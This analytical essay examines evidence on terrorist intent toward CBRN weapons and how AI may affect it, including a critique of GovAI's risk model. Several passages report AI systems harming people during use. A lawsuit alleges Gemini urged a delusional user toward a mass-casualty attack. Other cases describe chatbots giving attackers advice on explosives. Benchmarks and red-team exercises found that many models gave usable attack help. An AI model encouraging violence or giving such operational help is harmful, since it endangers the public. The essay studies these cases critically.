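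Western alarm most likely directed people who already wanted to kill Americans towards a particular weapon. It helped to move them from mass-casualty intent to interest in biology, and the project later became more serious. By al-Zawahiri's own account, the claim that the weapons were easy to make caught his attention. Public warnings that AI makes biological weapons easy to make contain the same claim, and Bergen observes that the heads of AI companies are now raising the alarm. Nobody has shown that any would-be attacker has taken up the idea from these warnings.

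The COVID-19 pandemic showed everyone how much damage a virus can do. However, Parachini and Gunaratna concluded in a 2022 RAND report, which Righetti cites, that it did not seem to make biological weapons more salient to the Islamic State or al-Qaeda. This is good evidence that publicity alone doesn't always produce interest, but it is weak evidence about lone actors, who have no supporters to protect. The warnings in the 1990s stressed that the weapons were easy to make, whereas the pandemic didn't make a virus any easier to build. Perhaps people need to believe that a weapon is both devastating and easy to make before they act, but two cases can't establish that.

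Violence also comes in waves. Righetti reports that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and that people with no connection to a group carried out about half of them. Some studies find that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them. Amodei writes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the following decades. He thinks killers were copying each other, because no new technology explains the change. He says this in a footnote without a source, so it deserves less weight than the studies of suicides and shootings.

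Imitation and ease of attack probably reinforce each other. During the surge of anthrax hoaxes in 1998, people needed only an envelope and some powder to imitate an attack, but hardly any of them could have obtained anthrax. If a successful biological attack became famous and was easy to copy, several more might soon follow. An average attempt rate from decades with few attempts would not predict such a cluster.

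### Could a chatbot supply the motive?

Joy and Amodei both worry mainly about technology giving people abilities they lack. A lawsuit against Google raises the possibility that a chatbot could also give someone a reason to attack. Joel Gavalas sued the company in a federal court in California in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son Jonathan, of Jupiter, Florida. O'Brien (2026) describes the allegations in an Associated Press report, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*.

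According to the lawsuit, Jonathan Gavalas talked to a voice version of Google's chatbot Gemini as if it were his wife, and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami International Airport. According to the complaint, as quoted in the Miami Herald, Gemini convinced him he had been chosen to lead a war to free it and pushed him to stage a "mass casualty attack" near the airport. In late September 2025 he allegedly went there in tactical gear, carrying knives, to look for a humanoid robot and intercept a truck. The truck never appeared, and he killed himself a few days later.

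Google offered its sympathy to the family and said it was reviewing the claims. The company said it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. It also said its models generally perform well in such conversations but are not perfect. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

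The case involved no CBRN weapon, and the only weapons in the reported allegations are knives. Even if everything in the complaint is true, Gavalas came close to violence for a few days, whereas a biological weapon would take months of steady work.

It's also hard to know what the chatbot caused. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Gavalas turned to Gemini for comfort while going through a divorce. He might have developed similar delusions without the chatbot, or he might have recovered. Complete records of the conversations would help show who first suggested violence and how Gemini responded, but not what he would have done otherwise. Edelson also represents the heirs of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. If so, a chatbot shaped a motive in that case too, but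 the target was one person rather than the public.

If courts accept these claims, they would weaken one of Amodei's reasons for hope. A disturbed person may not have the patience for a long project alone, but a chatbot that is always available and keeps confirming their delusion might help them persist for longer. There is no known case of this happening with a CBRN weapon. Such people would also be hard to count in advance. The reports don't link Gavalas to any extremist movement, so an estimate of intent based on membership in such movements would have left him out.

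## What have violent actors done with AI so far?

At first, extremists used generative AI mainly for propaganda. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, reports that the Islamic State's Afghan branch claimed two attacks in the spring of 2024 with AI-generated news bulletins. Propaganda reveals little about which weapons a group wants. Questions to AI systems about planning an attack reveal more, because the person asking usually has some kind of attack in mind.

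### Attacks planned with AI

| Attack | Weapon | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Vehicle bomb | Advice on explosives and tactics |
| Palm Springs, California, 2025 | Bomb | Research on explosives |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Knife | Planning and a manifesto |
| New York, June 2025 | Explosive device | Help with making the device |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Bomb | Learning about a rocket |
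| Tira, Israel | Knife | Advice on methods |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Guns | Months of conversation, some of it about gun violence |

None of these attacks involved a CBRN weapon. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026), another GNET article, discusses all of them except those in New York and Delhi. Varga has a commercial interest in the problem because he developed a product that monitors people's conversations with AI systems, but other reports support the main facts of the best-known cases.

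Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International hotel in Las Vegas, had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and tactics, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. He was a decorated special forces soldier and probably knew more about weapons than most chatbot users, so his questions are weak evidence that AI made the attack possible. His aim is also unclear. He killed himself at the scene, and Wells doubts that at least two of the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases were terrorism.

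The Palm Springs case is the most relevant to mass-casualty intent. The bomber thought it was wrong to bring people into existence, which is close to the beliefs that might lead someone to want humanity to end. He asked a chatbot about explosives and bombed a fertility clinic. The target fitted his belief, but destroying one clinic does very little to stop people having children. He chose a familiar weapon despite his unusually relevant ideology, though one case can't show how others with this belief would behave.

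The 16-year-old attacker in Pirkkala used ChatGPT during six months of preparation and then stabbed three classmates. Righetti expects most lone actors to persist with a biological weapon for less time than that. The comparison is loose, because planning a stabbing fits easily around school and involves no failed experiments, but it suggests that patience alone is a poor sign of how much harm someone wants to do.

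The evidence in the Delhi case is a charge sheet, cited by CSIS, that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026. The agency alleges that the main suspect, whom it links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned about making a rocket from both YouTube and ChatGPT. Investigators can establish what he searched for much more easily than what he could have built without the chatbot. In the New York case, the claim about AI comes from the suspect, who may have had a motive to blame someone or something else.

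Several groups are trying to count such cases. For *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) built a database of that year's plots and attacks and found a notable rise in the use of AI for planning. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a non-profit organisation, keeps a tracker of more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. The linked deaths occurred in attacks whose planners used AI, which doesn't mean that AI caused them.

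A rising count would also be expected if attackers' intentions had not changed. Someone who would have used a search engine ten years ago will probably use a chatbot now, as hundreds of millions of people do. Wells predicted in 2025 that AI would appear in more terrorism investigations for this reason alone. Attackers' choice of weapons is better evidence of whether their ambitions have changed, and it has mostly stayed the same. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 and reports that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods.

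### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

Most evidence about AI and terrorism comes from arrests and court papers. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, instead conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They came from both main factions, one of which is the Islamic State's West African branch. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published her study on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

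The former members described using AI to prepare missions, solve problems with weapons and explosives, keep operations secret and review what had gone wrong. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates this use from 2023 onwards. One interviewee said his faction had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said the factions had dedicated AI units and organised training. She said they had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers had thought.

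None of the AI use in the study involved research on CBRN weapons or plans to use them. The fighters wanted help with the war they were already fighting. Some were open to mass-casualty weapons, according to HSToday, and Juelich argues that this openness, combined with enthusiasm for AI, deserves attention. Under the five stages of intent, openness is less than interest in a particular weapon. A former fighter who says he is open to such weapons also hasn't committed to anything, and he no longer has any say in what the group does.

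The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter's explanation to Juelich for using AI: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Groups keep to weapons they know partly because experiments are dangerous. If fighters come to trust AI to make experiments safer, they may be more willing to try unfamiliar weapons, whether or not that trust is justified.

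The study has strengths that news reports lack. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and built up trust, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. People in those roles would have seen more of the group's planning than ordinary fighters.

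But the 27 people who agreed to be interviewed are not a representative sample of the movement. They may have misremembered, exaggerated what they knew, or credited AI with improvements that came from experience. Interviews also can't measure how much AI changed the results of the group's attacks, because there is no comparable group that fought the same war without AI.

Published sources disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023–24, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. When the interviewees were active matters more, and ADF Magazine puts that at 2024 at the latest. Their accounts therefore describe what fighters did with much weaker AI systems than those of 2026. This makes them poor evidence of what the group would attempt with a system that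 could give real help with biology, though they are still good evidence of how willing it was to adopt AI.

### A chatbot in the Gujarat ricin case

Of the cases described here, the ricin case in Gujarat most clearly links AI to a CBRN weapon. In an assessment cited by Alexe, the private firm Indago Technologies reported that the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot to research materials and suppliers. The claim is second-hand and does not establish what the chatbot told him or whether the answers helped.

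Even if the claim is right, the chatbot probably didn't give him the idea. According to the same assessment, he worked under the direction of a handler from the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and would-be poisoners had tried to make ricin for decades before chatbots existed. The case shows sustained pursuit of a toxin by someone who happened to use AI, but not that AI persuaded anyone to choose a toxin over a bomb or brought a contagious pathogen within a terrorist's reach.

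### Why flagged questions are poor evidence of intent

AI developers see many more questions about dangerous subjects than appear in court cases, and their safety systems flag some of these automatically. The number of flags is a poor measure of how many people want a weapon, because students, novelists, journalists, safety testers and people who have just watched a film about a plague ask about the same things as a would-be attacker.

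Alexe's own research illustrates the difficulty. She posed as a crime writer and asked a chatbot about viruses to test its safeguards. A developer reading the conversation would take her for either a novelist or a terrorist pretending to be one, though she was neither. She also describes biosecurity experts who tested several chatbots and shared alarming transcripts with the *New York Times*. Specialists know which questions to ask, so their conversations may look more dangerous than those of a real attacker with little training.

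The rarity of people with serious intent makes the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 seriously want a biological weapon. If its safety system flags all 100, but also one in every 1,000 harmless users, it will flag about 100,000 harmless people.

| Serious users | Harmless users flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged users who are serious |
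|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 100,000 | About 100,100 | 0.1% |
| 200 | About 100,000 | About 100,200 | 0.2% |

In the first row, about 999 of every 1,000 flagged users are harmless. In the second row, the number of serious users doubles, but total flags rise by only 0.1%. A popular television series about a pandemic could easily change the total by more than that. Flag counts would therefore not reveal even a large change in intent unless the system made far fewer mistakes than in this example or people examined the flagged accounts closely.

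Counts also miss anyone who doesn't use a company's chatbot. Some people instead run open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, and this use doesn't appear in any developer's records. CSIS found 368,944 text-generating models on the website Hugging Face in May 2026. Most of their users are surely harmless, but the most cautious attackers could be among them.

A flagged account can still belong to a real attacker, as in the Tumbler Ridge attack. According to news reports and lawsuits that Varga summarises, OpenAI's systems flagged the future attacker's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". The lawsuits allege that several employees recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's leaders decided the risk was not imminent and closed the account instead. The user opened another account and killed eight people the following February.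 OpenAI's chief executive later apologised to the community, and the company has said it would now refer such an account to the police.

The flag looks like a clear warning in hindsight because we know the user went on to commit a massacre. How much a similar flag should worry anyone depends on how many other accounts OpenAI flagged for the same reason and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. If one in ten did, such a flag is strong evidence of intent, but if only one in 100,000 did, it is very weak evidence. The lawsuits concern only this one account, so they don't show what the rate is.

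Evidence from outside the conversation is much better than the conversation itself for telling serious actors from curious people. Someone who asks about a poison and then buys equipment, lies to a supplier or contacts a terrorist group has done something a novelist has little reason to do. In the Cologne ricin case, the court could find intent partly because the defendant had made some ricin. His reading alone could have had an innocent explanation.

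### Tests of what models will answer

Researchers who put dangerous questions to AI systems can learn what help is available, but not whether anyone intends to use it. For example, Tech Against Terrorism launched a terrorism benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. The organisation graded almost 2,500 answers from 27 leading models and judged that around a third gave a would-be attacker usable help. Models whose safety controls had been removed complied with almost every request.

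The test was a pilot and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified. The testers asked each question separately and didn't press a model that refused. They therefore regard their result as a minimum. It may be a minimum for how often models comply, but not necessarily for how much the answers would help a real attacker. The graders compared each answer with what a person could find through a web search, and nobody tried to carry out an attack with either. "Uplift" here means a gain in information, which may be much larger than the gain in an attacker's chance of success.

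The organisation also found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information. Because the category includes explosives, the figure doesn't show how many models did this for biological or chemical weapons. A model also counted among the 15 if it gave only one such answer, however often it refused.

The news article *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported that about one-third of chatbots might help terrorists, but the figure is a share of answers. A single model can refuse one question and answer the next. The testers asked all the questions, so the test cannot show whether any terrorist wanted to ask them.

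In February 2026 Alice, a company that tests AI systems for safety, examined whether leading models would help lone actors with CBRN weapons or explosives, and repeatedly obtained operational guidance. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, reports this as a sign of weak safeguards. That's a fair conclusion about the models, but the exercise involved no real lone actors, so it doesn't show what violent actors have done with AI.

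### Gradual adoption or wider ambition?

Researchers draw two conclusions from these cases. Those who expect gradual adoption think terrorists will use AI to carry out familiar attacks somewhat better. CSIS expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest gain in competence among less capable attackers. Wells found no public case by September 2025 in which AI had supplied an ability that would have been hard to get otherwise. He contrasts terrorists with organised criminals, who quickly adopted AI for fraud. Many AI tools are free and simple to use, so he doubts that a lack of money or skill explains the difference.

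Broekaert and Clarke describe a theory that fits this view, in which violent extremists adopt tools that are cheap, easy to use and already on sale. The man who attacked a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had studied the area beforehand with smart glasses, a new technology, but he killed people by driving a truck into them, as earlier attackers had done.

Other researchers think the danger is growing faster. Heath, who also tests models as a consultant for OpenAI and Anthropic, cites recent research that treats AI as a "force multiplier" for terrorist groups. Juelich's findings are the best support for this view. The organisation they describe has specialist units and training courses, which go well beyond the occasional experiments that Wells described ten months earlier, and some of its former members did not rule out mass-casualty weapons.

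The disagreement is mostly about how quickly violent groups are adopting AI and how much it helps them. Juelich's study is good evidence that at least one group, Boko Haram, adopted it faster than the sceptics thought. The study also supports the sceptics on weapons, because Boko Haram used AI for guns, explosives and drones. AI can make a group much more dangerous without making it any more interested in biological weapons.

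The sceptics' evidence is less informative about the future. Most of these attackers used AI systems from 2025 or earlier, and the one laboratory trial of that generation found no clear gain for beginners. If those systems didn't make a biological weapon much easier to build, nobody had a strong new reason to try. So the absence of AI-assisted attempts with contagious pathogens doesn't show that attackers lack interest in them.

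None of the cases described here involves a plotter who gave up a workable bombing plan because a chatbot had convinced him that he could make a pathogen. Such a case would be much stronger evidence that AI was widening attackers' ambitions.

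## How have risk models put a number on intent?

Individual cases show that a few people have wanted these weapons, but a forecast of attacks needs the share of people who would attempt one in a given year. Righetti's GovAI report estimates this share in four ways and shows the working for each.

### The GovAI model

Righetti models a single threat, a lone actor who builds a virus and starts an epidemic, by multiplying six factors:

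1. the number of people with a given level of education and at least $10,000 to spend;
2. the share of them who could build a known virus in a working laboratory;
3. the share of those who could also manage the practical side, such as getting equipment and avoiding the police;
4. the attempt rate;
5. the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people;
6. the average number of deaths if it does.

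The first four factors differ between three types of people. "Science graduates" here means people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could build a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Could manage the rest | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
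| 90% range for attempts | 0.03–3 | 0.003–0.3 | 0.003–0.3 |

For biology PhDs, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the chance of an attack from this group is about 0.6% a year. The other two groups raise the total to about 0.8%. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, or one every 650 years or so, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% a year. Deaths average 2.5 million per epidemic, based on natural epidemics, and the simulations give about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

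Righetti then supposes that AI systems pass two tests. In a trial, they enable a further 10% of science graduates to build an influenza virus within three months, and a panel of judges rates the attack plans that people write with AI help as satisfactory. The number of capable people grows from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk grows by a smaller factor, from 0.15% to about 1%, because nearly all the newly capable people belong to groups with low attempt rates. Those rates remain low even after Righetti doubles them to allow for the attraction of an easier weapon.

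Righetti defines an attempt as at least a month of serious effort in a year. He chose that minimum because the laboratory work alone takes that long, and because it excludes people who would tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good, or even press a button to start one, but would never work towards it. The definition is sensible, but no dataset uses it. The sources behind the attempt rate either count recorded plots, completed shootings or members of online forums, or report experts' guesses.

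### Past CBRN cases

START's database lists 48 attempts by individuals to get a biological agent between 1993 and 2024, of which 13 did not involve a toxin. The education of about half the people is unknown, and at least half of the rest seem to have had a degree. Righetti therefore treats half of the 13 as science graduates and divides by the number of science graduates over 30 years:

$$\frac{13 \times 0.5}{21\ \text{million} \times 30\ \text{years}} \approx 0.01\ \text{per million people a year}$$

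Righetti points out two errors in this figure. It includes some people who would not have wanted an epidemic even if they could have caused one, which makes the rate too high, and it leaves out plots that never came to light, which makes the rate too low. Righetti assumes that these errors roughly cancel, though nobody knows the size of either. The share of graduates may also be too high, because reporters are more likely to mention a suspect's education if he is a scientist than if he left school at 16.

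A second calculation starts from organisations. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed groups that had sought CBRN weapons and judged which would have pursued a pandemic pathogen if they could have made one. She found one strong candidate, Aum Shinrikyo, and six weaker ones, including al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and RISE. Righetti counts these as about 2.5 cases since 1970, which gives roughly 0.002 per million.

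Most of these candidates don't belong in a model of lone actors. Righetti's own definition excludes Aum because too many people worked on its weapons. The list may also count bin Laden's followers twice, because it includes both al-Qaeda and the "World Islamic Front for Fighting Jews and Christians", which appears to be the alliance he announced in 1998.

In the main text, Righetti combines the two calculations by assuming two cases in 30 years. Among 20 million science graduates, that is about 0.003 cases per million graduates a year, but Righetti reports 0.01.

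### Other rare violence

Because so few people have tried to start an epidemic, Righetti also compares it with other kinds of violence that have better records.

| Event | Rate per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots who crash their planes on purpose | 0.3 (per million pilots) |
| Serial killers in the US | 0.3 at the peak in the 1980s, 0.05 in the early 2010s |
| Mass shootings in the US, 1976–2018 | 0.08 |
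| Mass shootings in public places in the US | 0.015 |
| Plots to kill a US president since 1945 | 0.0025 |

Righetti thinks attempts to start an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than most of these events, but also that many attempts are missing from the records. The report uses the rate of presidential assassination plots, which it puts at about 0.1 per million, as a rough match.

That figure looks like an arithmetic error. The average adult population since the Second World War was about 175 million, which makes roughly 14 billion person-years. With 32 known plots in that time, the rate is about one plot per 400 million person-years. The main text instead divides all 32 plots by 400 million. The report's appendix gives the lower rate, about 0.0025 per million person-years. The higher figure is 40 times that and is hard to believe, because it would make attempts to start an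 epidemic more than six times as common, per person, as public mass shootings in the United States.

Even with the right arithmetic, assassination is a strange reference class for epidemic terrorism. An assassin wants one famous victim and usually needs only a gun. The two crimes have little in common except that both are rare and take some planning. Righetti chose assassination because it seemed about as common as attempts to start an epidemic, so the result is still a guess about how common those attempts are.

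Pilots are a better match in one respect, because every airline pilot can already kill hundreds of strangers. The figure of 0.3 per million is therefore a true attempt rate among capable people, which is the input the model needs. But crashing a plane takes minutes, and the pilots who do it want to die. Mass shooters are a better match in their wish to kill indiscriminately, but most could not build a virus. The rates for pilots and for presidential plots differ by a factor of more than 100, so the choice of reference class affects the estimate far more than any error in counting the events within it.

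### Extreme beliefs

The third approach starts from ideas that could justify an epidemic: a wish to bring on the apocalypse, hatred of humanity, and the more extreme kinds of environmentalism. Righetti multiplies several estimates for the United States:

- about 0.05% to 0.5% of people sympathise with such ideas, judging by the size of forums on Reddit and by internet searches, compared with those for mainstream movements;
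- between 2% and 8% of sympathisers accept an extreme version, as in polls about suicide bombing and political murder, and Righetti allows for up to four times as many because these beliefs are more extreme to begin with;
- between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 of those extremists act in a given year, based mainly on American jihadists and far-right killers;
- between 10% and 50% of those who act would choose a pandemic.

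The product is between 0.00002 and 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Righetti calls this a lower bound because people may want to cause mass death without any ideology and because the calculation covers only three sets of beliefs.

The result is a lower bound only if none of the estimates behind it is too high, and at least two may be. The estimate of the share who act is based partly on Americans who joined jihadist organisations abroad. Those organisations recruited people and gave them somewhere to go, whereas a forum for people who dislike humanity does neither. The share who would choose a pandemic is a guess, and Righetti gives it a wide range to reflect that. Of the violent believers with known plots, RISE chose disease and Aum reportedly looked for Ebola, while Kaczynski and the Palm Springs bomber used explosives. If only 1% of those who act would choose a pandemic, the whole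 range of the result falls at least tenfold.

Forum membership is also a poor measure of belief. Some people join to argue, to joke or out of curiosity, and Righetti notes that the share of people joking may well be higher on fringe forums than on mainstream ones.

### Asking experts directly

The fourth source is a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated what share of biology PhDs and what share of science graduates would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon with the aim of killing more than 10,000 people. Most estimates ranged from 1 to 100 per million for biology PhDs and from 0.01 to 100 per million for science graduates.

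The top of that range isn't credible. At 100 per million, 2,000 science graduates would be working on a pandemic weapon every year. Two respondents gave answers of about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 biology PhDs or 20,000 science graduates. Righetti suspects some respondents misread the question, and treats the results as an upper bound.

That is reasonable, but it means the survey had little influence on the answer, since Righetti rejected the high forecasts for conflicting with a view formed from other evidence. The survey is more useful for showing how badly people handle very small numbers. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in 100 million, because neither corresponds to anything they have experienced.

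### From four estimates to three rates

| Source of the estimate | Attempts per million people a year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | About 0.01 | Close to a best guess |
| Other rare violence | About 0.1 (0.0025 in the appendix) | Close to a best guess |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002–0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey, science graduates | 0.01–100 | Upper bound |
| Survey, biology PhDs | 1–100 | Upper bound |

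Righetti gives the past cases and the other kinds of violence more weight than the survey, but gives no formula for combining them. The rate for science graduates, 0.03, is the midpoint between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. If the assassination figure is 0.0025 rather than 0.1, the midpoint falls to 0.005, a sixth of the original rate.

The appendix averages the estimates from violent incidents and from beliefs to get an even lower rate of one attempt per billion people a year, or 0.001 per million, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The appendix may date from an earlier draft, but its rate is one-thirtieth of the main model's, and using it would cut that group's share of the risk by the same factor.

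Another way to check the rates is to apply them to everyone in each group, since Righetti estimated them from whole groups rather than from their few capable members.

| Group | Attempts a year worldwide |
|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.05 |
| Science graduates | 0.6 |
| Others | 2 |

That makes between two and three attempts a year, or about 80 over 30 years at today's population. START's database has 13 attempts by individuals with biological agents other than toxins over a similar period, and that count would include non-contagious agents such as anthrax. Either the rates are too high or most attempts leave no trace, which could be true because most beginners would give up quickly and quietly. But if so, the rates depend mainly on an assumption about cases nobody has seen.

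The attempt rate for biology PhDs is supported by the least evidence and affects the result most. Neither the past cases nor the other violence gives a separate rate for them. Righetti sets their rate at ten times that of science graduates, partly because of the suspicions about Ivins and because survey respondents agreed that biologists were more likely to try. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. Righetti gives two main reasons for the wide range in the results: uncertainty about this group's attempt rate, and the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic.

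Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They included the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman and the scholar Kathleen Vogel, who has questioned how large the biological threat is. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1%. The superforecasters' estimate of the attempt rate among science graduates was about three times Righetti's.

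This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's numbers before giving their own, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The disagreement between individual reviewers is more informative, since some gave 90% ranges that did not overlap despite having read the same draft.

Any rate based on past cases also leaves out people who wanted such a weapon but thought they couldn't make or get one. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If so, the rate should rise steeply as these weapons become easier to make. Righetti's doubling allows for some increase, but there is no evidence for choosing a doubling over a tenfold increase or no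 increase.

### Who would be behind an attack?

Some models don't include an estimate of how many people would try. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether a biological attack is more likely to come from actors with few resources or from actors with many. They describe an attack as a chain of steps that starts with intent, and an actor has to complete every step. In their model, actors with few resources greatly outnumber those with many, and the chance of completing a step rises with an actor's resources along an S-shaped curve.

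If $n$ actors of one type each have a chance $p$ of completing any step, the expected number who complete all $N$ steps is

$$n \times p^{N}$$

Sandberg and Nelson find that the likely culprit is a strong actor when an attack takes many steps, but that weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of completing each step and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. If an attack takes ten steps, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.06 for the weak actors and 3.5 for the strong ones. If it takes three steps, the expected numbers are 270 and 7. When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most.

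The chain is a good way to think about AI, which might remove a step or make the hardest one easier. It also avoids the most doubtful number in Righetti's model, because comparing two kinds of actor doesn't require knowing how often either attacks. But the comparison does depend on their relative willingness. In the ten-step example, if the weak actors were 60 times as willing to start, an attack would be about equally likely to come from either kind. The weak actors could easily be that much more willing if the strong ones are governments that fear retaliation.

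### Asking for the total risk

Forecasters can also estimate the overall risk without splitting it into parts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025) reports such estimates from the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who answered Righetti's question about attempts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, asked for the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems reached several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

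These forecasts include a judgement about intent, but readers cannot extract it. The total covers accidents, states and organisations as well as lone actors. An expert who thinks many people would attack but few could succeed may give the same answer as one who thinks the reverse, although the two should react very differently to better AI.

The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. In Righetti's appendix, the survey's central estimate is that about 1 in 100,000 biology PhDs would try to cause an epidemic each year, or 1.5 attempts. The survey implies that about 11% of them could build the virus. Combined with Righetti's figures for the remaining steps, these estimates give a 2% yearly risk of an epidemic from biology PhDs alone, about seven times the median expert's figure for all human causes. Part of the gap exists because Righetti's definition of an epidemic uses a lower death toll,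 10,000 instead of 100,000. The rest suggests that people give higher numbers when they consider intent alone than when they consider the whole risk, which supports Righetti's decision to treat the survey's attempt rates as too high.

Forecasts of this kind have had one partial test. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the result of the 2025 laboratory trial, and superforecasters came closer than biosecurity experts or virologists. After learning the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. An accurate prediction of how beginners perform in a laboratory is a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement of capability, but it is little evidence that they can judge how many people want to kill.

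### The Lugar survey, twenty years on

Experts forecast attacks in an older survey, and enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with events. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee surveyed 85 specialists around the world in late 2004 and early 2005, according to Charles Digges (2005) of the environmental group Bellona. Lugar (2005), the committee's chairman, published the results in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*.

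| Type of attack, anywhere in the world | Average forecast for the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Radiological | 40% |
| Biological | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 30.5% |
| Nuclear | 29.2% |

The headline figures, a 50% chance of some such attack within five years and 70% within ten, came from compounding the separate answers, according to Fox News' *Study 50 Percent Chance of WMD Attack*. Compounding makes the total large even if each part is modest, and it usually assumes that the risks are independent. If the experts were all too pessimistic for the same reason, compounding would magnify their mistake. Averages can also be well above the typical respondent's estimate. The average ten-year forecast for a nuclear attack was 29%, while the median five-year forecast was 10%, according to the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005). The longer period explains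 only part of that difference.

In December 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, noted that the worst had not happened and that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year forecasts to prove accurate. By 2015 there had still been no nuclear attack, no radiological attack on a major part of a city and no major biological attack. The chemical forecast is harder to score because the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in 2013, which would count if the question covered states as well as terrorists.

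This record is some evidence, though not strong, that the experts were too pessimistic. If their averages had been right and the risks independent, the world would still have had a 29% chance of avoiding nuclear, radiological and biological attacks for ten years. With a 5% risk of each, the chance would have been 86%. The outcome therefore favours a 5% forecast over the experts' averages by about three to one. Forecasts of one epidemic every few hundred years, like Righetti's, are far harder to check, because decades without an attack would be likely whether the true rate was 0.1% or 0.001% a year.

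A statistical re-examination by Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works mainly for the US government, found unusually many answers between 50% and 59% (*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2024). One likely reason is that people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know, and a few such answers can considerably raise the average for a rare event. People also changed what the numbers meant when they repeated them. Johns Hopkins APL lists a 2005 paper by Pinker that quotes the four averages as the risk of an attack on the United States, although the question was about the whole world.

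### Attackers who adapt

All these methods assign an attack a probability, as engineers do for the failure of a valve. Critics object that attackers, unlike valves, can study the defences and look for a way round them. The US National Research Council made this criticism in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, its 2008 review of a government model that used experts' probability estimates for each choice a terrorist might make. The review recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their own goals.

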